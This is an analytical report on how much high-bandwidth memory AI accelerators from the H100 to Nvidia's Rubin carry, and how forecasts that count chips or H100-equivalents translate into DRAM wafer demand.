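# High-bandwidth memory per AI chip and the memory supply that compute scenarios require

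## What high-bandwidth memory does and what compute scenarios count

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the working memory inside the processors that train and run large AI models. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of it, and they have not been making enough. *AI Has a Memory Problem*, a mid-2026 commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that SK Hynix had sold its whole output for the year and had stopped taking orders for its main memory products. Forecasts of advanced AI usually describe future hardware as a number of chips or a quantity of computing power, and converting either figure into an amount of memory takes several steps.

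### Memory beside the processor

The numbers a processor works on are stored in memory. The standard kind is DRAM (dynamic random access memory), which CSIS's *The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch* describes as the conventional memory of laptops, phones and other consumer electronics. Manufacturers form DRAM circuits on silicon wafers and cut each wafer into small rectangles called dies. Today's PCs and servers mostly use a type of DRAM called DDR5. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is also DRAM and competes with DDR5 for the same wafers, but its dies have a different design and manufacturers assemble them differently.

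An HBM stack consists of DRAM dies, usually eight (8-high) or twelve (12-high), on top of a base die that handles control. Metal-filled holes through the silicon carry power and signals up the stack. In HBM3E, the generation in Nvidia's B300 processor, a stack holds 24 GB at 8-high and 36 GB at 12-high, according to Siemens (2026), which sells chip-design software. That is 3 GB per die. The standard for the next generation, HBM4, allows 16 dies of 4 GB each, or 64 GB per stack.

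The HBM stacks have to sit very close to the processor. Each HBM3E stack needs more than a thousand wires to reach it (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025, *Scaling the Memory Wall*), and an ordinary circuit board cannot carry wires that densely. Packaging firms therefore place the processor and the stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin layer that holds the wiring. HBM has to line the processor's edge, and two of the four edges are used for other connections, so designers who want more memory make the stacks taller.

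Each finished package, with its processor dies and HBM, counts as one accelerator, however many dies it holds. HBM can't be added after packaging, unlike DDR5, which a server's owner can often add later by plugging in another module. All of an accelerator's HBM must therefore be available when the factory packages it.

Capacity is how much data the memory holds, measured in gigabytes (GB), and bandwidth is how fast the processor can read that data, measured in terabytes per second (TB/s). Nvidia's H100, the leading accelerator of 2023 and 2024, has 80 GB and reads about 3 TB/s, so it needs about 27 milliseconds to read its entire memory. The later GB200 has 192 GB per processor and reads 8 TB/s, so a full read takes 24 milliseconds. Capacity more than doubled, but the time to read all of it changed little because bandwidth also rose.

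Chip designers use HBM for its bandwidth. Tom's Hardware's *Micron warns HBM wafer penalty is widening with every generation* reports figures that Raghu Sreeramaneni, an HBM designer at Micron, gave at the Hot Chips conference in August 2026. One HBM3E die can supply 256 GB/s, compared with about 8 GB/s from a DDR5 die. But HBM takes about three times the wafer area of DDR5 for the same capacity, and in a package with two processor dies, memory makes up around 90% of the silicon area.

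### What fills the memory

A language model consists of weights, also called parameters, which are numbers adjusted during training. The weights stay in HBM while the model is in use. The model writes its answer one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and the processor reads the weights again for every token. It also reads the KV cache, which holds intermediate results for each ongoing conversation or task so that the system doesn't have to recompute them. The cache grows with each new token. Patel and colleagues conclude that in most uses of language models, memory bandwidth becomes the limit before arithmetic does.

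Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, gives the example of a hypothetical model with 10 trillion parameters. At 4 bits, or half a byte, per parameter, the weights take up 5 TB. The weights alone would fill the memory of 63 H100s, or of 18 B300s with 288 GB each. A researcher quoted in Scientific American says the memory close to a processor is one or two orders of magnitude smaller than growing models need, and the H100 figure falls in that range.

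Conversations need memory in addition to the weights. Dean imagines a large future chip with 17.8 TB of HBM, of which 11 TB is left for the KV cache. He calculates that it could serve 440 copies of the model at once, each with 20,000 tokens of context. That is 25 GB per copy, and together the caches take more than twice the space of the weights. The 25 GB looks low. Dean assumes a model with 250 layers and a width of 50,000, so storing a full key and a full value (the K and V) at each layer for 20,000 tokens means 500 billion numbers, or 250 GB at 4 bits. Either the example assumes a cache compressed about tenfold, or its figure is ten times too small. Developers can shrink the cache, and a tenfold saving is plausible. But the memory one model needs can evidently change a great deal with assumptions about compression, which a count of chips doesn't include.

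Training needs memory for more than the weights. As the model processes a batch of data, it writes intermediate results, called activations, into HBM. It then computes a gradient for each weight, which gives the direction to adjust it, and an optimizer applies the adjustment. Adam, a common optimizer, keeps two running statistics per weight, so training stores four numbers per weight instead of one, in addition to the activations. This kind of training depends more on arithmetic than on memory bandwidth. In reinforcement learning, however, the model generates many attempts and learns from the scored results, so much of the work resembles ordinary use of the model and has the same memory needs.

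Operators already move rarely used parts of the KV cache from HBM to DDR5 or solid-state drives, which frees space in HBM but adds to demand for other memory. But Patel and colleagues argue that developers enlarge their models and contexts to fill whatever HBM a new generation brings, and stop using memory-saving techniques until they reach the limit again. If that is right, a given amount of computing doesn't require a fixed number of gigabytes, and the supply needed depends on how much memory designers actually install.

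### How scenarios count compute

The compute stock is the total AI computing power in a scenario at a given date. The simplest way to state it is as a number of physical chips. For example, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, cites Nvidia's count of 4 million Hopper accelerators (the H100 and its relatives) and 3 million of the later Blackwell generation shipped through October 2025. Readers still need to check whether a seller is counting packages or dies, because each Blackwell package holds two large processor dies, so a count of dies is twice as high.

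Chips differ so much in speed that most forecasters prefer to count in H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100 at a stated number format. Dean projects growth from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million in December 2027. Dean's conversion uses total processing performance, a measure from US export rules that multiplies operations per second by each number's length in bits; an H100 scores about 15,800. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* instead compares chips by their peak rate of 8-bit operations, and puts the actual cumulative stock at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. Neither conversion accounts for memory.

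A footnote by Kokotajlo and Lifland, in *AI 2027*, puts the two ways of counting next to each other. It breaks down the compute that China adds in the scenario in the year to mid-2026:

| Origin | Physical chips | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggled Nvidia GB300s | 60,000 | 450,000 | 7.5 |
| Huawei 910Cs | 2 million | 800,000 | 0.4 |
| Legal imports, such as Nvidia's H20 | about 1 million | 250,000 | 0.25 |

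The chips add up to roughly 3 million and the H100-equivalents to 1.5 million. Someone who multiplied the second total by the H100's 80 GB would get the memory of 1.5 million imaginary H100s, which tells us little about the 3 million real devices. ("Chip" is loose here as well, since GB300 is Nvidia's name for a module that joins B300 accelerators to a conventional processor.)

Some scenarios count electrical power. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that world AI capacity will rise from about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to around 370 by 2031. The choice of unit can change a country's share of the total. China holds about 5% of the world's compute in H100-equivalents but 11.5% in gigawatts, because its chips use more power for the same work. Estimating memory from gigawatts also takes an extra step, since one has to know which chips the power runs before working out how much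 memory they contain.

Europe 2031 lists HBM among the bottlenecks but gives no quantity. Dean's forecast treats HBM and advanced packaging as the two limits on chip production. In it, HBM production doubles each year, but a discount for harder manufacturing lowers that growth to about 1.65 times. The output of AI chips, measured by silicon area, grows at the same rate. This is a reasonable shortcut as long as each year's chips need as much HBM production per unit of area as the previous year's did. The production estimate doesn't give HBM in gigabytes, so it can't be used to check this.

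### From chips to wafers

The check needs only one line of arithmetic:

**DRAM wafers needed = accelerators × fitted GB per accelerator ÷ good GB of HBM per wafer**

"Accelerators" means physical packages. "Fitted" capacity is the memory physically in the package, which can be more than the usable capacity on the datasheet. "Good" gigabytes are those that end up in working stacks, since manufacturers lose some during production. If each bonding step succeeds 99% of the time, eight steps leave about 92% of stacks intact, and twelve leave about 89%. Patel and colleagues use this kind of calculation and warn that it overstates the yield of tall stacks, because small defects that are harmless in a few layers can add up to a failure in many.

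Suppose a scenario calls for one million accelerators. At the H100's 80 GB each, they need 80 million GB of memory, or 0.08 exabytes (an exabyte, EB, is a billion gigabytes). At the B300's 288 GB each, they need 0.288 EB. If memory output per wafer is the same, the B300s require 3.6 times as many memory wafers as the H100s.

A stock in H100-equivalents needs one more step, because the number of accelerators is the number of H100-equivalents divided by the H100-equivalents in each accelerator. So:

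**DRAM wafers needed = H100-equivalents × (fitted GB ÷ H100-equivalents per accelerator) ÷ good GB of HBM per wafer**

The term in brackets is memory per unit of computing power, and it strongly affects the memory forecast. If a new accelerator had five times the H100's computing power and five times its memory, a forecast in H100-equivalents at 80 GB per unit would give the right total, while a forecast in chips at 80 GB each would be too low by a factor of five. If memory grew more slowly than computing power, the forecast in H100-equivalents would overestimate the memory needed.

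The published work most similar to this method is Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*, a dataset that estimates demand for parts from chip volumes, a parts list for each chip and assumptions about manufacturing losses. It covers Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon chips through the end of 2025. But it measures HBM in dollars, and the price per gigabyte changes during a shortage. For a separate series on the bandwidth of HBM shipped, Epoch AI had to model the split between the H100 and H200 because Nvidia's financial reports combine them. The H100 has 80 GB of HBM and the H200 has 141 GB, so a count of "Hopper accelerators" could mean an average of anywhere from 80 to 141 GB per chip.

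A bare count also omits timing, because a compute stock builds up over years while a memory factory's output is measured per year. In Dean's forecast, the stock grows from 40 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 to 100 million at the end of 2027, so 2027 requires enough memory for the 60 million new units, plus whatever replaces accelerators that fail or retire. Replacement matters because HBM faults are the leading cause of accelerator failures in large data centers, according to Patel and colleagues. Memory makers also have to start the wafers well before the finished accelerators join the stock.

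The count also excludes DRAM elsewhere in the machine. Servers use DDR5 or similar memory for their conventional processors, and some of the KV cache is stored there. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) covers only the chip, which is sensible for a study of chip parts, but the wafers for that other memory come from the same world supply.

Does a count of chips, then, understate the memory supply that a scenario requires, and if so by how much?

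## How memory per accelerator rose from the H100 to Rubin

The memory a compute scenario requires depends partly on which chips the scenario counts. The H100's 80 GB per chip was about right for Nvidia's sales in 2023. That figure is too low by a factor of 3.6 for the B300, which arrived about three years after the H100, and for the B300's successor, Rubin, which Nvidia said was ramping into full production at the end of May 2026.

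### Stacks, dies and gigabits

Three numbers determine how much HBM an accelerator has:

**Capacity in GB = stacks × dies per stack × gigabits per die ÷ 8**

Memory makers rate their dies in gigabits, so dividing by eight converts the total to gigabytes. The H100 has five stacks of eight 16-gigabit dies, which gives 5 × 8 × 16 ÷ 8 = 80 GB. The "fitted" column below shows the results of the same calculation for the later models.

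| Accelerator | First shipments | Stacks | Dies per stack | Gigabits per die | Fitted GB | Usable GB | Bandwidth, TB/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 2022 | 5 | 8 | 16 | 80 | 80 | 3.35 |
| H200 | 2024 | 6 | 8 | 24 | 144 | 141 | 4.8 |
| B200 | late 2024 | 8 | 8 | 24 | 192 | 180 | 8 |
| B300 | second half of 2025 | 8 | 12 | 24 | 288 | 279 | 8 |
| Rubin | second half of 2026 | 8 | 12 | 24 | 288 | 288 | 19.2 |

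The usable capacities and bandwidths of the first three chips come from *Chip Specifications*, a table by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. Rubin's come from Nvidia's specifications.

Each new chip gained memory in a different way. Between the H100 and the H200, Nvidia added a sixth stack and memory makers went from 16-gigabit to 24-gigabit dies. The B200 has two processor dies in its package, and their longer combined edge made room for two more stacks. The B300 kept eight stacks but increased each from eight dies to twelve. Over the whole period, the number of stacks grew by a factor of 1.6, the dies per stack by 1.5 and the capacity of each die by 1.5, so memory per package grew by a factor of 3.6. The number of DRAM dies in a package went from 40 to 96.

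From the B300 to Rubin, none of the three changed. Nvidia moved to HBM4, but it used stacks of the same height and capacity as before. The HBM4 standard would have allowed much more: eight stacks of 64 GB come to 512 GB. (Nvidia planned a larger memory for Rubin Ultra, the version due next.)

The flat figure covers only HBM, and other memory in the rack grew a lot. For the GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 B300s, Nvidia lists 17 TB of LPDDR5X, a low-power DRAM that serves the CPUs. That is about 236 GB per accelerator. The Rubin rack can have up to 54 TB, or 750 GB per accelerator, but the real figure will often be lower because buyers can choose smaller modules. Chu, Patel and Nishball (2026), in *Vera Rubin*, put the range at roughly 1 to 1.5 TB for each Vera, the CPU that serves two Rubins.

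Noetra, a company building a national AI facility in Japan, has announced that it plans to use 27,500 Rubin GPUs and 13,750 Vera CPUs. The Rubins need 7.9 million GB of HBM, and the Veras need between 14 and 21 million GB of LPDDR5X. A gigabyte of HBM takes far more wafer area than a gigabyte of LPDDR5X, so the LPDDR5X doesn't need two or three times as much wafer area as the HBM. Still, total DRAM per accelerator kept growing in 2026, even though HBM per accelerator did not.

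### Fitted and usable capacity

The H200 has 144 GB of memory in its package, but Nvidia lists 141 GB. Estimates of wafer use should count all 144 GB, because the unlisted 3 GB also had to be made. Nvidia doesn't usually explain the gap. One plausible reason is that a reserve would let it sell packages in which a small part of the memory is faulty.

The gap between reported figures is larger for the B200. Nvidia gave 192 GB per processor when it announced this generation, and HotHardware's *NVIDIA Unveils Blackwell Ultra GB300 Amped With 288GB Of HBM3e* has the same figure. But SemiAnalysis lists 180 GB for the version in eight-processor servers, which is consistent with the 1.4 TB Nvidia gives for such a server. Across 3 million accelerators, the 12 GB difference (about 6%) would come to 36 million GB, as much memory as 450,000 H100s have.

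Sources give at least three memory capacities for the B300. TechInsights' *Blackwell Ultra Emphasizes AI Inference* (2025) lists 288 GB, and Nvidia has also written "up to 288 GB". Nvidia's datasheet lists 279 GB. An eight-processor B300 server has 2.1 TB in total, or roughly 260 to 275 GB per processor, depending on how Nvidia rounded. All three figures are consistent with eight 36 GB stacks, with different amounts of memory held back.

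Comparing Nvidia's listed memory capacities can give a false impression of growth. Nvidia lists 20 TB of HBM for the rack of 72 B300s and 20.7 TB for the rack of 72 Rubins, an apparent gain of 3 or 4%. Both racks have the same amount of installed memory, and only the usable share went up.

### Why designers added memory

The simplest reason memory per accelerator rose is that models became too large to fit in one processor's memory. More memory per processor lets operators split a model across fewer processors, which reduces the traffic between them.

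The memory left over after loading a model's weights grew by a larger factor than total memory. A trillion-parameter model takes up 500 GB at 4 bits per parameter. That leaves 140 GB for KV caches on a server with eight H100s, which has 640 GB in total, and 1,600 GB on a server with eight B300s, which has 2,100 GB. Total memory therefore rose by a factor of 3.3, while the memory available for KV caches rose by a factor of 11.

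More memory makes a processor more productive by letting it handle more conversations at once. Each pass over the weights yields one token for every conversation in the group, called a batch, so a batch of 50 yields 50 tokens instead of one. But the KV caches of all 50 conversations have to fit in memory together. Nvidia therefore advertises the B300's extra memory as a way to run larger batches.

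Contexts have also become longer. Nvidia's engineers said at the Hot Chips conference in August 2026 that typical inputs had grown from between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to between 100,000 and 400,000 (ServeTheHome, *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026*, 2026). They attributed the change to AI agents, which work through long tasks and call on other software as they go. Dean's hypothetical 10-trillion-parameter model used 25 GB of cache for 20,000 tokens. At 400,000 tokens, it would need 500 GB for one task, more than a Rubin holds.

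Nvidia has a commercial interest in this account because it sells the memory along with the processor. But the memory needed for weights and caches can be calculated without relying on Nvidia's claims, and developers can offset only part of the growth by compressing the cache.

Nvidia's B300 (2025) has 50% more memory than the B200, which makes room for more conversations. But it reads that memory at the same 8 TB/s, so a full read takes 36 milliseconds instead of 24. If each new token in a conversation requires a full read, the conversation can't advance faster than about 28 tokens a second. (Many large models use only some of their weights for each token, which raises the limit.) Rubin (2026) has the same 288 GB as the B300 but reads it in 15 milliseconds, or 67 times a second, so each conversation can advance faster.

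Prefill, the phase in which a model processes the user's input before writing anything, is limited by arithmetic and leaves most of HBM's bandwidth unused. Nvidia designed a separate accelerator for prefill, the Rubin CPX, with GDDR7, the cheaper DRAM used in graphics cards. Such an accelerator would increase a chip count without adding to HBM demand. However, Chu and colleagues report that Nvidia then began exploring versions with HBM. Prices of ordinary DRAM had risen sharply while long-term contracts kept HBM prices steadier, so much of the saving from GDDR7 had disappeared.

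### Rubin's changing bandwidth

Nvidia kept Rubin's capacity at 288 GB but revised its bandwidth twice. It advertised 13 TB/s at its GTC conference in March 2025 and up to 22 TB/s by early 2026. Chu and colleagues attribute the increase to competition, since AMD's next accelerator would otherwise have had faster memory. Nvidia's final specifications, published in autumn 2026, list 19.2 TB/s.

These changes come from the speed of each connection. An HBM4 stack has 2,048 data connections, twice as many as an HBM3E stack. ServerNews' *NVIDIA скорректировала характеристики GPU Rubin, снизив пропускную способность HBM4 и NVLink* (2026) gives the speeds behind the last two figures:

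- At 10.75 gigabits per second per connection, a stack supplies 2.75 TB/s and eight stacks supply 22 TB/s.
- At 9.375 gigabits per second, a stack supplies 2.4 TB/s and eight supply 19.2 TB/s.

The original 13 TB/s needed only about 6.3 gigabits per second per pin. Nvidia later asked memory makers for speeds well above the HBM4 standard. In February 2026, Chu and colleagues wrote that the makers were struggling to reach those speeds and predicted that the first shipments would run at closer to 20 TB/s, which was nearly right. According to TecStudio's *Nvidia quebra o silêncio sobre specs do Vera Rubin* (2026), Nvidia says the earlier numbers were preliminary targets and the new ones are what the system sustains in volume production. The lower figure is still 2.4 times the B300's.

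Rubin needs the same number of gigabytes at 13, 19.2 or 22 TB/s, but fewer of the memory dies produced are usable at higher speeds. A die that works at 9 gigabits per second is useless to a customer who requires 10.75. The higher target also reduced the number of potential suppliers. Chu and colleagues judged in February that Micron was "effectively out of the picture" for Rubin's HBM4. By accepting 13% less speed, Nvidia should have been able to use more of each wafer's output, and perhaps more suppliers.

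According to ServerNews, the final specifications cut the eight-Rubin server's memory from 2.3 TB to 2 TB and its bandwidth from 176 to 130 TB/s. This is puzzling because eight full Rubins would have 2.3 TB and 154 TB/s. Both new totals fit packages with seven working stacks instead of eight. Seven stacks of 36 GB and 2.4 TB/s each give 252 GB and 16.8 TB/s per processor, or 2.02 TB and 134 TB/s for eight processors.

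This could be a coincidence of rounding. TecStudio also reports 130 TB/s but describes the capacity per processor as unchanged. In late November, Nvidia's page for the server still listed 2.3 TB and 176 TB/s, marked as preliminary. If the packages have seven working stacks, the wafer estimate depends on whether the eighth is absent or disabled, because omitting it would save 36 GB of memory per accelerator, while disabling it would save none unless the stack was faulty anyway.

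### Dies and packages

The estimate can be off by a factor of two because Nvidia has used "GPU" both for the package and for each of the two processor dies in a Blackwell or Rubin package. At GTC in 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced that the company would count each die as a GPU from then on, so the Rubin rack, which has 72 packages, became the "NVL144". In late December 2025, Nvidia went back to counting packages, and the same rack is now the Vera Rubin NVL72. Similarly, TechInsights called the eight-package B300 server the HGX B300 NVL16 in 2025, and Nvidia now sells it as the HGX B300, with eight GPUs.

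The rack has 20.7 TB of memory under either name. That is 288 GB for each of its 72 GPU packages, or 144 GB for each of its 144 processor dies. Nvidia's current specifications also count "chips", with 12 in each Rubin: two processor dies, two smaller dies for connections and eight HBM stacks. By that count, the rack has 1,296 chips, including those in its other components, or 16 GB per chip.

Combining a unit count from one source with a memory capacity from another can misstate total HBM by a factor of two, because some sources count packages and others count dies. The 3 million Blackwell accelerators shipped through October 2025 contain 6 million dies and, at 192 GB per package, need 0.58 EB of HBM. Multiplying the 6 million "GPUs" cited in a speech by the 192 GB listed on a datasheet gives 1.15 EB, twice the true amount. Multiplying the number of packages by the memory of one die gives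 half the true amount.

A reported capacity of 144 GB per GPU may be the memory per die rather than per package, but one H200 package also has 144 GB. The safest way to check is to divide the total memory of the server or rack by the number of packages in it.

### Separating the H100 from the H200

Most of the accelerators Nvidia sold in 2024 were Hoppers, and any estimate of how much memory they contained depends on how many were H200s.

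Epoch AI estimated the split with an S-shaped curve, the usual pattern when one product replaces another. Three quantities define the curve: the date at which H200s made up half of shipments, the time they took to go from 20% to 80%, and the share at which they levelled off. Epoch's researchers drew many random combinations of the three and gave more weight to those that agreed with six pieces of public evidence. Four of the six are rough shares for particular quarters. The last column here applies 80 and 144 GB to them:

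| Quarter | H200 share of Hopper shipments | Average fitted GB |
|---|---|---|
| Q2 2024 | 5% | 83 |
| Q3 2024 | 25% | 96 |
| Q4 2024 | 55% | 115 |
| Q1 2025 | 85% | 134 |

Average memory per Hopper accelerator rose by about 60% in nine months, an increase that a count of accelerators would miss. If Nvidia had shipped equal numbers in each quarter of 2024, with no H200s in the first, the average for the year would be about 94 GB. Using the H100's 80 GB for every accelerator would understate total memory by 15%, and using the H200's 144 GB would overstate it by more than 50%.

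The quarterly shares are less certain than they look, because most rest on statements by TrendForce, a market research firm, that described the trend in words. For the third quarter of 2024, TrendForce wrote that the H200's share was still limited, which Epoch interpreted as 25%. The other evidence consists of two totals: Huang's figure of 4 million Hoppers sold outside China through October 2025, and Epoch's estimate that Nvidia had made about 2 million H200s. Epoch inferred the second total from an American rule that limits H200 exports to China to half of cumulative US sales. According to press reports, up to 1 million H200s were meant for China, which would imply a total of about 2 million. If 700,000 of those were unsold at the start of 2026, as reported, 1.3 million would have shipped.

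Epoch needed the H200 share to estimate total bandwidth. The H200 has 43% more bandwidth than the H100 but 80% more fitted memory, so an error in that share distorts an estimate of total memory nearly twice as much as it distorts Epoch's bandwidth estimate.

### Other designers and the fleet average

AMD has generally put more memory on its accelerators than Nvidia. Its MI300X had 192 GB in 2023, when the H100 had 80 GB, and the MI325X and MI355X followed with 256 GB and 288 GB. The MI455X has twelve stacks of 36 GB, for a total of 432 GB, which is 50% more than Rubin.

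Google and Amazon design accelerators for their own data centers, usually with less memory per chip. Google's TPU v5p of 2023 has 95 GB. Trillium, a smaller model from the following year, has 32 GB, and Ironwood, the seventh generation, has 192 GB. Amazon went from 96 GB in Trainium2 to 144 GB in Trainium3. Both companies build systems from many less powerful chips, so their chips make up a larger share of the world's accelerators by number than by computing power.

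If a scenario's new accelerators were one third Rubins, one third Ironwoods and one third Trainium3s, they would average 208 GB, and assuming 288 GB per chip would overstate the memory by 38%. Adding an equal number of MI455Xs would raise the average to 264 GB. Whether 288 GB is too high or too low depends on who is buying, which a scenario that gives only a number of chips doesn't specify.

Counting every chip in use lowers the average further, because it includes older ones. If between a third and a half of the 4 million Hoppers were H200s, and the 3 million Blackwells had 192 GB each, then Nvidia's accelerators shipped through October 2025 averaged between 140 and 146 GB. The B300s among them would raise that somewhat. By then Nvidia was already selling an accelerator with twice as much. This average is the right figure for memory already in data centers, but a scenario's future growth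 consists of new chips, for which memory makers have to supply the capacity of the models then on sale.

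## Whether memory grew faster than computing power

A B300 has 3.6 times the H100's memory but also does at least 2.5 times as much arithmetic, so a given amount of computing power requires fewer B300s than H100s. If a scenario counts B300s as individual chips, assuming 80 GB each understates their memory by a factor of 3.6. The error is smaller if the scenario counts H100-equivalents, because only memory growth beyond the growth in computing power is left out. With Rubin, there may be no such error, because memory may not have grown faster than computing power since the H100.

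### Gigabytes per petaFLOP/s

The simplest test is to divide each accelerator's memory by its arithmetic speed. One petaFLOP/s (PFLOP/s) is 10^15 operations per second. Processors calculate faster when each number has fewer bits, but the numbers are less precise. BF16, a format common in training, has 16 bits, FP8 has 8 and FP4 has 4.

The dense rates below come from Nvidia's H100 and H200 datasheets and its pages for the GB200, GB300 and Vera Rubin racks. The memory figures are installed capacity.

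| Accelerator | Fitted GB | BF16 PFLOP/s | FP8 PFLOP/s | FP4 PFLOP/s | GB per PFLOP/s, BF16 | GB per PFLOP/s, FP8 | GB per PFLOP/s, FP4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 80 | 0.99 | 1.98 | none | 81 | 40 | none |
| H200 | 144 | 0.99 | 1.98 | none | 146 | 73 | none |
| B200 | 192 | 2.5 | 5 | 10 | 77 | 38 | 19 |
| B300 | 288 | 2.5 | 5 | 15 | 115 | 58 | 19 |
| Rubin | 288 | 4 | 17.5 | 35 | 72 | 16 | 8 |

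Memory per PFLOP/s of BF16 compute shows no steady trend. The H200 has by far the most, because Nvidia gave it more memory than the H100 but the same computing power. The B300 comes second for a similar reason, at least in BF16 and FP8. The B200 and Rubin both have slightly less memory per PFLOP/s than the 2022 H100.

Memory per unit of FP8 compute follows the same trend as memory per unit of BF16 compute up to the B300, because the FP8 rate on Hopper and Blackwell is exactly twice the BF16 rate. Rubin has no more memory than the B300, but its BF16 rate is 1.6 times as high and its FP8 rate is 3.5 times as high, so memory per FP8 PFLOP/s falls from 58 to 16 gigabytes.

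Several of these inputs are easy to get wrong because vendors often quote sparse rates, which assume that the processor can skip half the numbers in a matrix. Nvidia's H100 datasheet lists a sparse rate of 1,979 teraFLOP/s for BF16, and the dense rate is half that. But halving a listed rate doesn't always give the dense rate. Rubin's listed 4 PFLOP/s is already dense, and halving it would give 144 GB per PFLOP/s, wrongly suggesting that memory had grown much faster than computing power. For the B300, Nvidia lists 20 PFLOP/s sparse and 15 dense in FP4, so halving the sparse rate gives too low a figure. Rubin's advertised 50 PFLOP/s in FP4 is sparse, but Nvidia has printed it beside Blackwell's dense 10. When both rates are dense, Rubin is 3.5 times as fast as the B200, rather than the 5 times those figures imply.

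The ratio of memory to computing power also depends slightly on the version of the chip. In Nvidia's eight-processor servers, the B200 and B300 run at 2.25 PFLOP/s in BF16 instead of 2.5, probably because they draw less power there. The B200 therefore has 85 GB per PFLOP/s and the B300 has 128.

Comparing chips by their speed in INT8, the integer version of 8-bit arithmetic, can also mislead, because Nvidia almost removed INT8 from its newest chips. Rubin performs 250 trillion INT8 operations per second, against the H100's 1,980 trillion, so a conversion based on INT8 would count a Rubin as an eighth of an H100.

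### Memory per H100-equivalent

Dividing a chip's memory by its BF16 speed relative to the H100 gives its memory per H100-equivalent. A B300 has 288 GB and 2.53 times the H100's speed, so it has 288 ÷ 2.53 = 114 GB per H100-equivalent. A Rubin has the same memory but 4.04 times the H100's speed, which gives 71 GB.

The table repeats this for four conversion methods. The H100 has no FP4 arithmetic, so the fourth column compares the newer chips' FP4 rate with the H100's FP8 rate, as Nvidia does. The last column uses total processing performance, the measure in Dean's forecast, at whichever format gives the highest value.

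| Accelerator | GB per chip | GB per H100e, BF16 | GB per H100e, FP8 | GB per H100e, FP4 against FP8 | GB per H100e, total processing performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| H200 | 144 | 144 | 144 | 144 | 144 |
| B200 | 192 | 76 | 76 | 38 | 76 |
| B300 | 288 | 114 | 114 | 38 | 76 |
| Rubin | 288 | 71 | 33 | 16 | 33 |

If a scenario adds one million accelerators and assumes 80 GB for each, it requires 80 million GB of memory, but one million B300s or Rubins would need 288 million GB. If the scenario instead adds one million H100-equivalents in BF16, it needs about 396,000 B300s with 114 million GB, or 247,000 Rubins with 71 million GB. Assuming 80 GB per H100-equivalent gives 80 million GB, which is 30% too low for the B300s and 12% too high for the Rubins. In FP8, the same million H100-equivalents need only 113,000 Rubins with 33 million GB, so the 80 GB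 assumption gives almost two and a half times the memory required.

So the hidden multiplier of 3.6 is real for physical chips and mostly disappears for H100-equivalents. On Rubin it turns into a discount.

The size of the discount depends on the number format. One Rubin counts as 4 H100s in BF16, 9 in FP8, and 18 if its FP4 rate is compared with the H100's FP8 rate. Using the sparse 50 PFLOP/s rate would give 25. The chip has 288 GB of memory in every case. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* uses dense 8-bit rates, either FP8 or INT8. On that basis, memory per H100-equivalent falls by more than two thirds when a stock shifts from B300s to Rubins.

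A forecaster might reasonably prefer the lower-precision formats, since developers have been moving to them. ServeTheHome reported that at Hot Chips in August 2026, Nvidia described its move from FP8 weights in 2023 to FP4 and then to Rubin's "adaptive sparsity", which skips near-zero values as the model runs. If people use the chips this way, BF16 figures understate what a Rubin can do.

Shorter numbers also take up less memory. According to Nvidia, its FP4 format needs about 1.8 times less space than FP8, rather than two times less, because it also stores scaling factors. An H100 can hold about 40 billion FP8 numbers per PFLOP/s of FP8 speed. A B300 has half as many gigabytes per PFLOP/s, but it can hold about 35 billion FP4 numbers per PFLOP/s of FP4 speed, only 14% fewer. Rubin can hold about 15 billion, so the switch from FP8 to FP4 explains only part of its decline. This doesn't affect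 the wafer estimate, which depends on gigabytes regardless of what developers store in them.

*AI 2027*'s footnote on China's compute leaves the memory of its smuggled chips uncertain by a factor of two. It counts 60,000 GB300s as 450,000 H100-equivalents, or 7.5 each, without giving the calculation. "GB300" could mean a single B300, whose FP4 rate is about 7.5 times the H100's FP8 rate. But a GB300 module has two B300s, each worth 3.8 H100s in total processing performance, which also gives about 7.5. The 60,000 have 17 million GB of HBM if they are single accelerators and 35 million GB if they are modules. The larger figure is close to the 36 million GB that 450,000 H100s would have at 80 GB each. The module reading is somewhat more likely because Dean uses total processing performance in the same project.

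### Google's chips

Google's TPUs are a useful check because Google designs them separately from Nvidia's chips and has less reason to follow Nvidia's balance of memory and arithmetic. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a running list of its publications, puts TPU shipments by Broadcom, which helps Google produce them, at roughly 800,000 chips in the third quarter of 2026. Those chips had the computing power of 2 million H100s, or 2.5 H100s per TPU.

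If all the TPUs were Ironwoods with 192 GB each, they would have 77 GB per H100-equivalent, nearly the same as the H100 and the B200. The real mix is uncertain. The number of TPUs rose by about 65% in one quarter while their total computing power doubled, so the average TPU became about 20% more powerful. Epoch attributes this to a shift towards more powerful models, and if those have more than 192 GB, 77 GB is too low. Still, the average TPU would need 285 GB to match the B300's 114 GB per H100-equivalent.

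An Ironwood chip has two thirds of a B300's memory. Per H100-equivalent, it also has about two thirds as much as a B300 if its speed is close to the quarterly average, and more than twice as much as a Rubin. Rubin ranks well above Ironwood by memory per chip but below it by memory per unit of 8-bit computing power.

### Shipped bandwidth

Datasheets describe single chips, and Epoch AI's series on memory bandwidth is the nearest thing to a measurement of the world's stock. Epoch AI estimates that the AI chips shipped since 2022 have a combined bandwidth of 70 million TB/s, and that this total has grown by a factor of 4.1 a year.

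Epoch AI estimated total memory bandwidth by multiplying each chip's bandwidth by its quarterly shipments for Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei. The researchers sampled shipments from a distribution reflecting the uncertainty in their sales data. For chips with several versions, they used the most popular version's bandwidth, or a geometric mean if they could not tell which version was most popular. Varying these inputs gave 90% intervals of 68 to 75 million TB/s for total bandwidth and 4.0 to 4.5 times a year for its growth. The series leaves out smaller makers such as Cerebras and includes chips that have not yet been installed or have since worn out.

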